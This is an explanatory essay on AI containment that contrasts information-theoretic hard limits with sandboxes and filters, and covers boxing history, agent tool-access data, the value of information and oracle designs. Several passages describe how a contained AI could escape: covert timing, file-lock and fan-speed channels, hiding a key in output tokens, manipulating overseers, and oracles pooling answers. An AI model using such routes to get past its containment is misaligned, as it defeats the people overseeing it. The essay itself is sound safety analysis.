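# Can useful AI agents be contained by hard limits?

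## Two kinds of limit on an AI agent

Containment is the attempt to make an AI system safe by restricting what it can reach, regardless of what it would do without the restriction. Older texts call this "boxing" or "confinement". LessWrong's reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)* names two challenges: preventing the system from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing someone to let it out. Members of the forum have debated the subject since at least 2008. For a long time, the debate consisted of thought experiments about machines far more intelligent than people. Containment became an engineering problem when companies began to sell AI agents, which take a series of actions through tools rather than only answering questions. An agent might edit files, run programs, send email or place orders, so whoever deploys one has to decide what it may touch and how to enforce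 that.

Some ways of enforcing it get weaker as agents become more capable, and others do not. Two imaginary systems show the difference.

Suppose an AI system can affect the world only by lighting either a red lamp or a green one in answer to each question. Each answer carries at most one bit, the information in a choice between two possibilities, so ten answers can convey at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different messages. A more intelligent system will choose between the lamps better, but it still cannot convey more than ten bits in ten answers.

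Now suppose another system runs on an ordinary server with a network connection, behind a filter. The filter is a program that checks the destination of every outgoing message against a list of approved addresses and discards any message whose destination is not on the list. If both the program and the list are right, the system can reach only the approved addresses. But the program may misread an unusual form of address, or an administrator may have approved a site that forwards messages elsewhere. Once the system finds such a fault, it can reach far more than anyone intended, and a more capable system is better at finding faults.

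The lamps are a *capability-independent limit*, or hard limit, which is a bound that no increase in the agent's intelligence can overcome, provided its stated premises hold. The filter is an *implementation-dependent limit*, which is a restriction that holds only while the software, hardware and configuration enforcing it have no exploitable fault. Engineers in other fields have long relied on protections that work whatever the rest of the machine is doing. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when the plant loses active control.

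Most of the vocabulary for describing such systems comes from computer security. A channel is any path by which information or influence passes between the agent and the world, such as the lamps or the network connection. Egress is traffic that leaves the contained environment. The filter's list is an allowlist, which names the destinations or actions permitted to a contained program. A sandbox is software that restricts which files, networks and system functions a program can reach, and it often includes an egress filter. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends running each of an agent's components under explicit limits, with a partial view of the file system, bounded network access and no passwords except those expressly granted. It says a sandbox stops protecting completely if a component breaks out into an unrestricted command line, calls a helper program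 that runs outside the sandbox, or communicates over an unfiltered channel.

The word "actuator" comes from control engineering. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* explains that a control loop uses a sensor, a function and an actuator to steer a variable. A thermostat, for example, uses a heater to steer a room's temperature. For an AI agent, an actuator is anything it uses to change the world, from a payment to a robot arm.

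### The argument

A pessimistic conclusion about commercial agents follows from this distinction, given some further claims about what agents are for.

1. Hard limits mostly restrict information. They cap how many bits can pass between an agent and the world.
2. The work that customers pay agents to do needs wide channels, tools and actuators.
3. A cap loose enough to let that work through is also loose enough to let serious harm through.
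4. Therefore, in so far as containment is what keeps a useful agent safe, its safety rests on implementation-dependent limits.

The conclusion depends on step 3, which is easy to leave out. It means that confidence in containment has to come from the quality of the engineering relative to the skill of the system inside. It does not mean that useful agents are unsafe, since a well-made sandbox may hold for years and an agent with no tendency to do harm may never test it.

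Hard limits tend to concern information because a limit that holds against any intelligence cannot depend on predicting what the agent will think of. The number of lamps fixes the number of possible answers, and we can work this out without knowing how the system reasons. A few physical limits also hold however clever the program is. For example, a robot arm cannot lift more than its motors can. Step 1 includes the word "mostly" because of these physical limits.

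In support of step 3, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that narrowing a channel need not reduce harm in proportion. For example, a program might handle confidential medical records and be able to pass only a bit or so to an outsider. If the program has no purposes of its own, it has no reason to leak one fragment of the records over another, and most single bits of a medical record are harmless. But a strategic program can use its one bit to reveal the most damaging fact, such as whether a particular person has a particular diagnosis, as long as the outsider already knows which fact the bit will convey. The limit on bits still holds, since it is a property of the channel and applies to any sender, but it doesn't follow that a small leak does little harm.

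That supports step 3, though it also makes the lamps somewhat less reassuring. Schroeder de Witt grants that narrowing the channel does protect people when the harm is spread over many bits, so that a thief would need most of a database to do real damage. How useful a hard limit on information is therefore depends on how much harm the worst short message could do, which varies by deployment.

### Where the argument comes from

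In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a precaution for machines more intelligent than their makers. People would build them first inside simulated worlds and watch their behaviour before giving them any access to the real one. Ideally the simulation would be leakproof, letting nothing escape, but Chalmers observed that this is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system that has no effect on people is of no use to them, and as soon as they observe it, information has left the simulation and begun to affect them. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes the same dilemma in terms of secrecy. Imprisoning a machine completely in a virtual world means keeping all information about the real world secret from it, so it cannot help with any real problem.

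Chalmers also worried about information leaking in. A system that had read human texts could model its observers and behave in ways that led them to release it, even if it never spoke to them directly. He thought that a vastly superhuman system that wanted to leave would almost certainly manage it. He still recommended simulated worlds for the earlier and weaker systems, which people could study for a time before lowering the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication.

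The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) treated the ideal as a problem in computer security. *Leakproofing the singularity* defined the "AI confinement problem" as the challenge of keeping an artificial intelligence in an environment from which it can exchange no information with the outside unless the people in charge have authorised the exchange. He proposed a protocol built on what he called safe questions, which a person could answer without the machine's help. Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each needing about three years to develop and test, and doesn't know which is more promising. The scientist asks the machine which to try first. The answer fits in one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer wastes three years that the scientist might have lost anyway.

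If enough such questions exist, this is a small counterexample to the idea that a tightly contained system must be worthless. Sceptics have doubted that enough exist, and have asked what would stop people from gradually relaxing the rules once the answers proved valuable. Yampolskiy himself claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for general readers, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes to buy researchers some time. Nine years after the protocol, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he reported general agreement that restricting what a superintelligent system can do is at best a temporary measure. He was deliberately analysing the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, so his conclusion does not apply directly to an agent that books travel.

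*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) came closer to engineering practice. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) It starts with a research team that wants to test such a system before using it but finds that the testing itself may be dangerous. A container has to block unintended channels as well as official ones. Disconnecting the computer from every network does not block them all, and the sandboxes and virtual machines that might block the rest still have bugs. Restricting the system to multiple-choice answers protects well but makes the system much less useful. The paper nearly states steps 1 and 2, though it is about a laboratory test rather than a product.

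The commercial side is clearest in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic. They call an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete "safe but useless". Companies connect their systems to the internet and to customers' email because systems with that access earn more. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an AI can act through people, as it would if it were allowed to talk only to a woman named Alice and she followed its instructions for building a technology she did not understand.

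Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that letting an AI affect the world so that people can use it means losing the safety. This claim is stronger than the numbered argument because it treats every useful channel as dangerous, but a choice between two cures may be useful without being very dangerous. Their case is most persuasive when the output is a long design that no human can check, and less persuasive when a person can understand the answer or would have been willing to act on either of the possible answers.

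### What has to be built

Every hard limit, including the lamps, depends on engineering. A hard limit is a theorem with premises, and somebody has to build something that makes the premises true. The lamps limit the system to one bit per answer only if they are its sole channel. If an observer can also see how long each answer takes, the system can send extra bits by answering quickly or slowly. It can do this because the theorem's premise is false for that machine, not because its intelligence has overcome the theorem.

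Computer scientists have known about this difficulty since Butler Lampson (1973) asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program leaked nothing to its owner. Lampson distinguished the channels a program legitimately uses, such as its bill for services, from covert channels, which carry information although nobody meant them to. One of his examples uses a rule that prevents two programs from reading and writing the same file at once. The confined program opens or closes a file, and a second program tests whether the file is available, which gives it a yes or a no. Three such files are enough to send a steady stream of bits.

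In another example, the program varies how much computing it does relative to its input and output, and another program running on the same machine detects the change in performance. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the effect is not zero. Yampolskiy suggests that a system that controls its processor's cooling fan could vary the fan's speed to send Morse code.

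Lampson found a rule that would be sufficient for confinement, which he called total isolation: the confined program calls no other program at all. He immediately judged it "quite impractical", because a program makes implicit calls on the operating system whenever it reads data or takes its turn on the processor. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and whoever writes that operating system has to find every possible leak and block it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested a cheaper course, which was to bound the capacity of the covert channels. (A channel's capacity is the greatest number of bits per use, or per second, that it can carry reliably.)

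*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) shows how far somebody might go to make the premises true. It includes a building plan for the container of a proposed AI called BoMAI. The human operator works inside a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot take the machine apart. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. The paper puts the cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company, and the risk to the operator below that of a coal miner. Sound can still travel along the supports that hold the boxes in place, and the paper sketches one way to cancel the vibrations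 but does not claim to have solved the problem.

Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a restriction to hold. For the two lamps, it might be a switch, some wiring and a well-sealed room. For the network filter, it includes the filtering program, the allowlist, the operating system and the processor, amounting to many millions of lines of code and a chip that few people fully understand.

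Moon and Varshney's proposal falls somewhere between these. They prove that the software layer that carries out an agent's requests will never perform an action that breaks the stated policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI requests. The proof treats the AI as an arbitrary source of requests, so it applies however capable the AI is. They state that the theorem assumes "effect exclusivity", meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the layer they checked. The guarantee also relies on trusting the policy itself, the correspondence between the mathematical model and the running system, the proof-checking software and its compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. The proof does not cover the sandbox, the operating system's kernel or the hardware.

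The two kinds of limit therefore differ partly in degree, according to how much has to be built correctly and how simple it is. The lamps do well on both counts, since a few competent people could inspect the whole apparatus in an afternoon, and the filter does badly. A difference in kind remains only if the premises of the hard limit hold. Greater intelligence then gains the lamp system nothing, whereas the filter must have no exploitable fault, which is harder to achieve as the system behind it gets better at exploiting faults. A clever system can still attack the premises of a hard limit by finding a channel that the builders overlooked, but a simple apparatus gives it fewer places to look. Each tool that an agent needs for its work, such as a browser, a database connection or a payment account, adds to what the builders must get right.

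## How much access paid agent work takes

Step 2 of the argument is that the work customers pay agents to do needs wide channels, tools and actuators. If that is wrong, a company could keep its systems behind something like the two lamps and lose little money. People argued about a version of this claim years before anyone sold agents.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2011 the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool". A tool AI works out which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result, and a person decides what to do. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one but does not drive the car.

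Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only give advice will lose to agents in the market. Customers ultimately want to be taken to their destination rather than advised on the route. Having a person approve every step also slows the process. If the human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the program can't make the system more than twice as fast.

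The incentive to remove the person grows as the program improves. If a program takes five minutes to reach a decision and a person takes another five to approve it, removing the person doubles the speed. If a better program needs only ten seconds, removing the person makes the process 31 times as fast. The person may also stop improving the decisions. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by the humans' own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

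Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more efficiently than one that takes whatever people give it. This supports step 2 less strongly than the economic argument does, because a sealed machine could make many of the choices Branwen gives as examples, such as which part of an image to examine or which training example to study next. Only some of the examples, such as searching the internet, need outside access.

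The forum post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources and may be better at the job than anyone else available, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out.

These incentives matter for containment because a strict box protects the public only if every owner of a dangerous system uses one. If one company lets its AI act directly, its competitors have a commercial reason to do the same. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise attributes AI companies' current work on agents to demand from users.

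But an agent can act without human approval and still have narrow access. A high-frequency trading program makes decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve them, yet its owner can restrict it to trading a few securities. If the economic argument is right, companies will stop having people approve what their agents do, but how much access they then give those agents has to be measured.

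### What agents are connected to

The largest count so far covers tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers that each offer an agent one or more tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 19,388 of these servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, and found 177,436 tools on them. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analysed it, or changed something outside the agent. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

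Half of the published tools only read, and 36% act. Weighted by downloads, the order reverses:

| What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses data | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Changes something | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The share of downloads going to tools that act rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Stein classes these as general-purpose because they give agents access to environments that the tool's maker does not control. General-purpose tools went from 41% to 50% of downloads. This trend makes it harder to contain agents with narrow interfaces, because the worst case is obvious for a tool that can only look up train times but not for a browser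 that can reach any page the network allows.

The download figures are a rough proxy for use. They cover only 3,854 of the servers, and they record installations rather than tool calls. Stein also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so if somebody installs a calendar server only to read appointments, its tools for changing appointments are counted too. This last flaw is less serious for containment, because unused tools still add to what security engineers call an agent's *blast radius*, the most damage it could do with the access it has.

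Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, drawn at random from the traffic of customers who build on its Claude models. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of them. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

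These figures are mildly reassuring about present harm, though 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. They are much less informative about access, because an agent that edits a file needs permission to write to it even if it could undo the edit, and the same permission may let it do things nobody can undo. Anthropic also could not tell which calls had real effects. Some of the trades may never have taken place, and many of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests.

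The same study timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which works on a user's files and runs commands. After a human message, it worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. Because the rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic suspects that users were also learning to trust the product with longer jobs. Demand has kept growing, and a later Anthropic analysis put the average user's time with Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

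*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents from public material and correspondence with developers. It includes only agents that can write to a computer and choose their own tools, so it shows what forms such access takes but not how common it is. All five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages. The four command-line agents edit files and run terminal commands, and eight of the 13 business platforms act through connectors to customer records. Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, so their customers can add tools from the pool that Stein counted.

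An agent can do paid work without access to the whole internet. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a "natural sandbox" that limits the agents' effect on outsiders. But once deployed, a Breeze agent can run inside the company without approval whenever a record changes.

These three studies establish that a large market exists for agents with wide access, and that the access is widening. They are weaker evidence that valuable work *needs* wide access, because all three covered only systems that use tools. They would not include a model that reads X-rays and returns "refer" or "do not refer". The census also doesn't show whether developers chose tools out of need or convenience. A developer may install a browser tool because it is quicker than setting up five narrow connections that would have been enough.

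### How many bits a job takes

Some arithmetic shows how wide these channels are. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. If the list has 200,000 entries, each token is a choice among 200,000 possibilities and carries at most

log<sub>2</sub> 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits.

An agent that writes a million tokens over a long job can therefore send at most about 17.6 million bits, or 2.2 megabytes. The two-lamp system would need 17.6 million answers to send as much.

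This is a hard limit as long as the agent's only channel is its choice of tokens. The true figure for useful text is much lower, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish, which a customer would notice. Most of what an agent writes also never leaves its workspace, because it consists of notes to itself and commands whose results only the agent reads.

If the builders let out only the finished product, a 1,000-token correction to a program, the ceiling drops to about 17,600 bits. But an agent could hide a 256-bit cryptographic key in 15 freely chosen tokens of that correction, using less than 2% of the ceiling. A ceiling high enough for even a modest piece of software therefore leaves room for a serious secret, which supports step 3 of the argument.

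A cap on bits also doesn't limit the power of the tools attached to the channel. If an agent's output goes to a program that can carry out any of 1,024 commands, ten bits are enough to choose one, and one of the commands may delete a database. A person reading the same ten bits on a screen might do nothing.

### What a bit can be worth

The best reply to step 2 is that an answer's value need not grow with its length. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear of them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler can stake everything each time, and each one-bit message doubles the gambler's money.

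Now suppose the wire is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p* = 1 − *q*. A gambler who still stakes everything has the highest average winnings but will eventually lose the lot. Kelly instead had the gambler stake a fixed fraction *f* of the current capital on every game. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so over a long run the capital grows at a rate of

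*G* = *q* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *f*) + *p* log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *f*)

doublings per bet. The rate is highest when *f* = *q* − *p*, and it then equals

*G* = 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *q*.

This is also the rate at which the wire carries information about the games. Information theorists call this quantity *mutual information*, the average amount by which a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. Before the tip, the gambler has one bit of uncertainty about who won.

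Take a tip that is right 90% of the time. The best stake is 0.9 − 0.1, or 80% of the capital. The tip carries

1 + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 + 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 ≈ 0.531 bits,

so the capital grows by a factor of 2<sup>0.531</sup>, about 1.44, per bet. A gambler who starts with $100 and wins nine bets out of ten multiplies the money by 1.8 nine times and by 0.2 once, and finishes with about $3,967. Without the wire, no betting strategy on these games makes the capital grow in the long run. Staking everything would leave the gambler with nothing about 65% of the time after ten bets.

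Kelly's gambler is a special case of a bound that Barron and Cover (1988) proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*. In any stock market, side information raises the best growth rate of an investor's wealth by at most the mutual information between the side information and the market. Each bit can at most double the wealth that the investor would otherwise have had. Erkip and Cover (1998) observe in *The Efficiency of Investment Information* that markets in general have no neat formula for the best portfolio or its growth rate, so a bound that holds without one is useful.

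A bit of information can also be worth nothing. Barron and Cover give the example of two stocks. The first always returns what the investor put in. The second returns either half or three-quarters of it, with equal chances, and a tip reveals which. The tip carries a full bit, but no sensible investor would buy the second stock either way.

The theorem caps the multiple by which wealth grows, so more growth requires more bits. But the same multiple is worth more to someone with more at stake, so the theorem supports step 2 less than it first seems to. A gambler with $1,000 who stakes 80% of it on the 90% tip has an expected profit of $640. With $1 billion, the expected profit is $640 million, and the wire still carries 0.531 bits. A system behind a very narrow channel could therefore earn a fortune for an owner who already has a great deal of money for it to direct.

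The theory depends on conditions that rarely hold exactly. The investor must be able to reinvest the profits and vary the stakes, and somebody must keep accepting the bets at the same odds. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on the best bet, and a tip that is right 90% of the time is then worth an average of 80 cents a week at even odds. The doubling rule does not apply to a single large decision, such as Yampolskiy's choice between two cancer treatments. The value of the answer then depends on how much better one option is than the other, and that difference can be enormous.

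### Work with short answers

Short answers suit work where people can list the options beforehand, the hard part is choosing among them, and somebody else can carry out the choice. Branwen's essay describes an AI that learns from a large set of chemical structures and then classifies new ones as promising or not, leaving doctors to run the trials. Naming the best candidate in a library of a million compounds takes 20 bits, while marking every compound as promising or not takes up to a million. The same model may therefore need a narrow channel or a wide one, depending on what the customer asks for.

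The rough ceilings below assume a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens wherever the answer is free text.

| Output | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| Buy, sell or hold one security | 1.6 |
| The best of a million compounds | 20 |
| A route with 30 junctions and three exits at each | 48 |
| An email of 200 tokens | 3,500 |
| A program of 10,000 tokens | 176,000 |

A model with a narrow output may still need broad input. To choose a compound well, for example, it may have to read every chemical database its owner has. The builders can load that data before they seal the machine, which keeps the limit on output intact. This works less well when the answer depends on fresh information, such as current traffic, because the machine then needs an incoming channel for as long as it runs.

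Software is the clearest case of work without short answers, because the product is itself text. A customer who asks for a program cannot list the acceptable programs in advance and have the agent pick one. The agent usually also has to run its code and read the errors, although it can do much of this in a closed workspace. Most customers currently use agents for software. It accounts for nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and Stein found that servers mainly for software and other computing work made up 90% of server downloads, in a sample that leans towards developers. Step 2 therefore describes the present market for agents fairly well, although it is false of some valuable AI work.

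Agents that handle correspondence also write long answers, often to people outside the company who may act on them. A firm could shorten the answers by having the agent choose among 64 approved replies, so each answer would carry six bits. That would work for questions about opening hours, but a customer with an unusual complaint would get a reply that didn't fit the problem well, and handling such complaints is much of the reason the firm wanted an agent.

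Operations work, such as keeping a company's servers running, often takes only short instructions, like restarting a machine or restoring yesterday's version. An engineer could put a few dozen of these on a menu and let the agent pick, so each choice would carry very little information. This limit is a real protection if every item is harmless at any time and in any order. But if the menu includes shutting down the payment system, the agent can do that with a single choice, and an agent that could never shut anything down would be of little use to the engineer in an emergency.

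## A question-answering system limited to a few bits

An *oracle* is an AI system that may only answer questions. An oracle whose answers are limited to a few bits is the closest thing to the two lamps that a laboratory might actually run. Most discussion of oracles concerns systems that answer at any length. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed several methods of controlling such a system and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of AI.

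Even a perfectly sealed oracle can act through the people who read its answers. It might bribe or blackmail them, or pretend to mean well until they give it more control.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it. Such an oracle always gives that answer. They proposed two changes to the set-up, either of which would make it give a useful answer instead.

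### A short list of answers

People can remove the option of an answer that helps the oracle escape by making it choose from a list of permitted answers, written before they ask anything. The list may contain only "yes" and "no", or it may name every company on a stock exchange. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a *low-bandwidth oracle*. Its builders can let it read as much as they like, but each answer chosen from a list of *N* conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits.

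When nobody can list the possible answers to a question beforehand, one proposal is to estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones, but nobody knows that length. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wanted the strictest containers to block any message complex enough to manipulate a person, but they left open how much information could still get through.

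After the oracle answers, people act on the answer, wait, and reward the oracle by how things turn out. If the question is which of |*L*| companies' shares will do best over the next week, the reward might be

(|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1),

where *r* is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With four companies, the best choice earns 1 and the others earn 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

Because people see the answer before the week is over, the oracle may earn its reward by causing what it predicts. For example, investors who hear that a share will rise may buy it and push the price up. A good question is therefore one whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had given no answer. Some other questions need an artificial comparison. To find out which research project is most likely to succeed, people could fund both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, and reward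 the oracle by how much better its choice did.

A list of safe answers can become unsafe when people use it more than once. Suppose they are confident that any five-bit message is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half, but together the halves make a ten-bit message that nobody has vetted. Checking the first half before running the second oracle avoids the problem. Otherwise each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it leads to their release. A single oracle that valued its rewards over many questions could do the same alone, so Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that each oracle care only about the reward for its one answer.

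### Answers that nobody reads

Their other design is the *counterfactual oracle*, which may answer at any length. People ask it to predict something they can measure, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle writes down its prediction, and then one of two things happens:

- Usually, people switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and then read the prediction.
- Occasionally, at random, the apparatus hides the prediction from everyone for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*. An automatic system keeps the hidden prediction, waits three months and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

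The oracle has to answer before it knows whether its answer will be read or erased. The reward is zero whenever anybody reads the answer, so a message that talked people into releasing the oracle would get no reward. The oracle is rewarded only for accuracy when the answer is erased. Suppose that reward is −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *F* is the actual price and *o* is the prediction. The average reward is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. After an erasure nobody has read *o*, so *o* cannot influence *F*, and the oracle does best by honestly predicting what the price would be if nobody saw the prediction.

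Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction is public, investors and consumers respond to it, and the company makes 70% of what it would have made otherwise plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would make 6 without a public prediction, publishing a prediction of 6 makes that prediction wrong, because the company then makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A public prediction of 10.5 would come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so training for accuracy would push an ordinary oracle toward it. The counterfactual oracle learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones.

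A drawback of this safeguard is that the answers describe a world in which nobody read them. In *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong grants that such an answer may mean nothing real to the people who get it, though he thinks a surprising amount of good work is still possible. The erasures also create extra work. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is erased, so that the automatic system has a result to compare the answer with. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question, since the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

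*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces the design's causal links and confirms that the oracle's reward no longer depends on the state of the actual world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) refines the design so that the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

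The counterfactual oracle, however, has no hard limit on what it can send. It is safe if its only aim is to get the reward. A system that picked up another aim in training could give up the reward and write whatever served that aim, and people would usually read it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly argues that the protection depends on which counterfactual the designers choose, how the model represents it internally and how several oracles interact, and that the versions people have some idea how to build are less safe than some others. A cap on bits works whatever the system's aims are, so it is the better test of how far a hard limit can go.

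### What the cap buys

Armstrong and O'Rourke require a list with no dangerous answers, but people can rarely be sure of that. A more useful calculation allows for a small risk from each answer.

Suppose the oracle can send any of *N* messages. Suppose also that each message would lead to disaster with probability at most *ε* if it were sent *blindly*, meaning that it was chosen in advance without any knowledge of the state of the world. If a sender who knows everything chooses the message instead, the chance of disaster is still limited, for the following reasons.

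1. For each message, gather all the states of the world in which that message would lead to disaster. The actual world is one of these states with probability at most *ε*.
2. The sender has to send one of the *N* messages. Disaster can therefore follow only if the actual world belongs to at least one of the *N* collections.
3. The probability of belonging to at least one collection is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities.

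So the probability of disaster is at most *Nε*. This bound holds however intelligent the sender is, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the sender chooses.

For example, the oracle might know a safe's random nine-digit combination, and a person outside will type in whichever number a codebook lists beside the oracle's message. Any given number opens the safe with probability 10<sup>−9</sup>. With a ten-bit message, the codebook has 1,024 entries, and the chance that one of them is the right combination is about one in a million. With 30 bits, the codebook can list every combination, so the oracle can always open the safe.

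| What the oracle may send | *N* | Highest chance of disaster if *ε* = 10<sup>−9</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| One of two lamps | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| Ten bits | 1,024 | 1 in a million |
| One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The best of a million compounds | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | No protection |

Thirty bits is less than two tokens of text. Making every message a thousand times less risky adds only ten bits to the allowance. The bound would protect people from a 200-token email only if *ε* were below about 10<sup>−1,060</sup>, and nobody could defend such a figure.

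The example of the compounds shows how the oracle's intelligence adds to the risk. Suppose each of a million candidate drugs has a one-in-a-million chance of some catastrophic delayed effect that no trial would reveal. A chemist who picks at random runs a one-in-a-million risk. But if the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that the library contains at least one such drug, and a malicious oracle that could recognise it would recommend it. The danger comes from letting a hostile expert choose among a million answers, even though allowing any one of them would not be careless.

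People have to estimate *ε*, because no theorem supplies its value. A rough check is to ask whether they would be content to act on a random answer. In Yampolskiy's question about two candidate cures, the scientist would be content to do so, because he or she meant to try one or the other anyway. If an early-warning system is used to determine whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, the answer also takes one bit, but a random "yes" might start a war.

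### Asking more than once

A laboratory that has built an oracle will want to ask it many questions. If each answer can do harm only by itself, the risks add up. A thousand ten-bit answers then carry a total risk of at most 1,000 × 1,024 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, or about one in a thousand.

The total risk grows much faster if harm can build up across answers. An oracle that chooses between two versions of each line of a computer program has largely written the program by the end. The risk then depends on the number of possible sequences of answers. Suppose any sequence, sent blindly, leads to disaster with probability at most 10<sup>−9</sup>. Two ten-bit answers allow about a million sequences and a risk of up to about one in a thousand. A third answer takes the number of sequences past a billion, so the bound on the risk exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. The two-lamp oracle reaches the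 same point at its thirtieth question.

Wiping the oracle's memory between questions is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't reset the bit allowance. The unfinished program still contains the oracle's earlier choices, and a fresh copy that reads the program can continue from there.

Statisticians face the same problem when they reuse data. An analyst who keeps testing ideas on one reserved data set will eventually find an idea that fits it by luck. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observed that if all the results so far fit into *k* bits, the analyst can be in at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different situations. If the next test misleads the analyst with probability at most *β* in each of those situations, it does so overall with probability at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>*β*, which is the oracle's bound in different notation.

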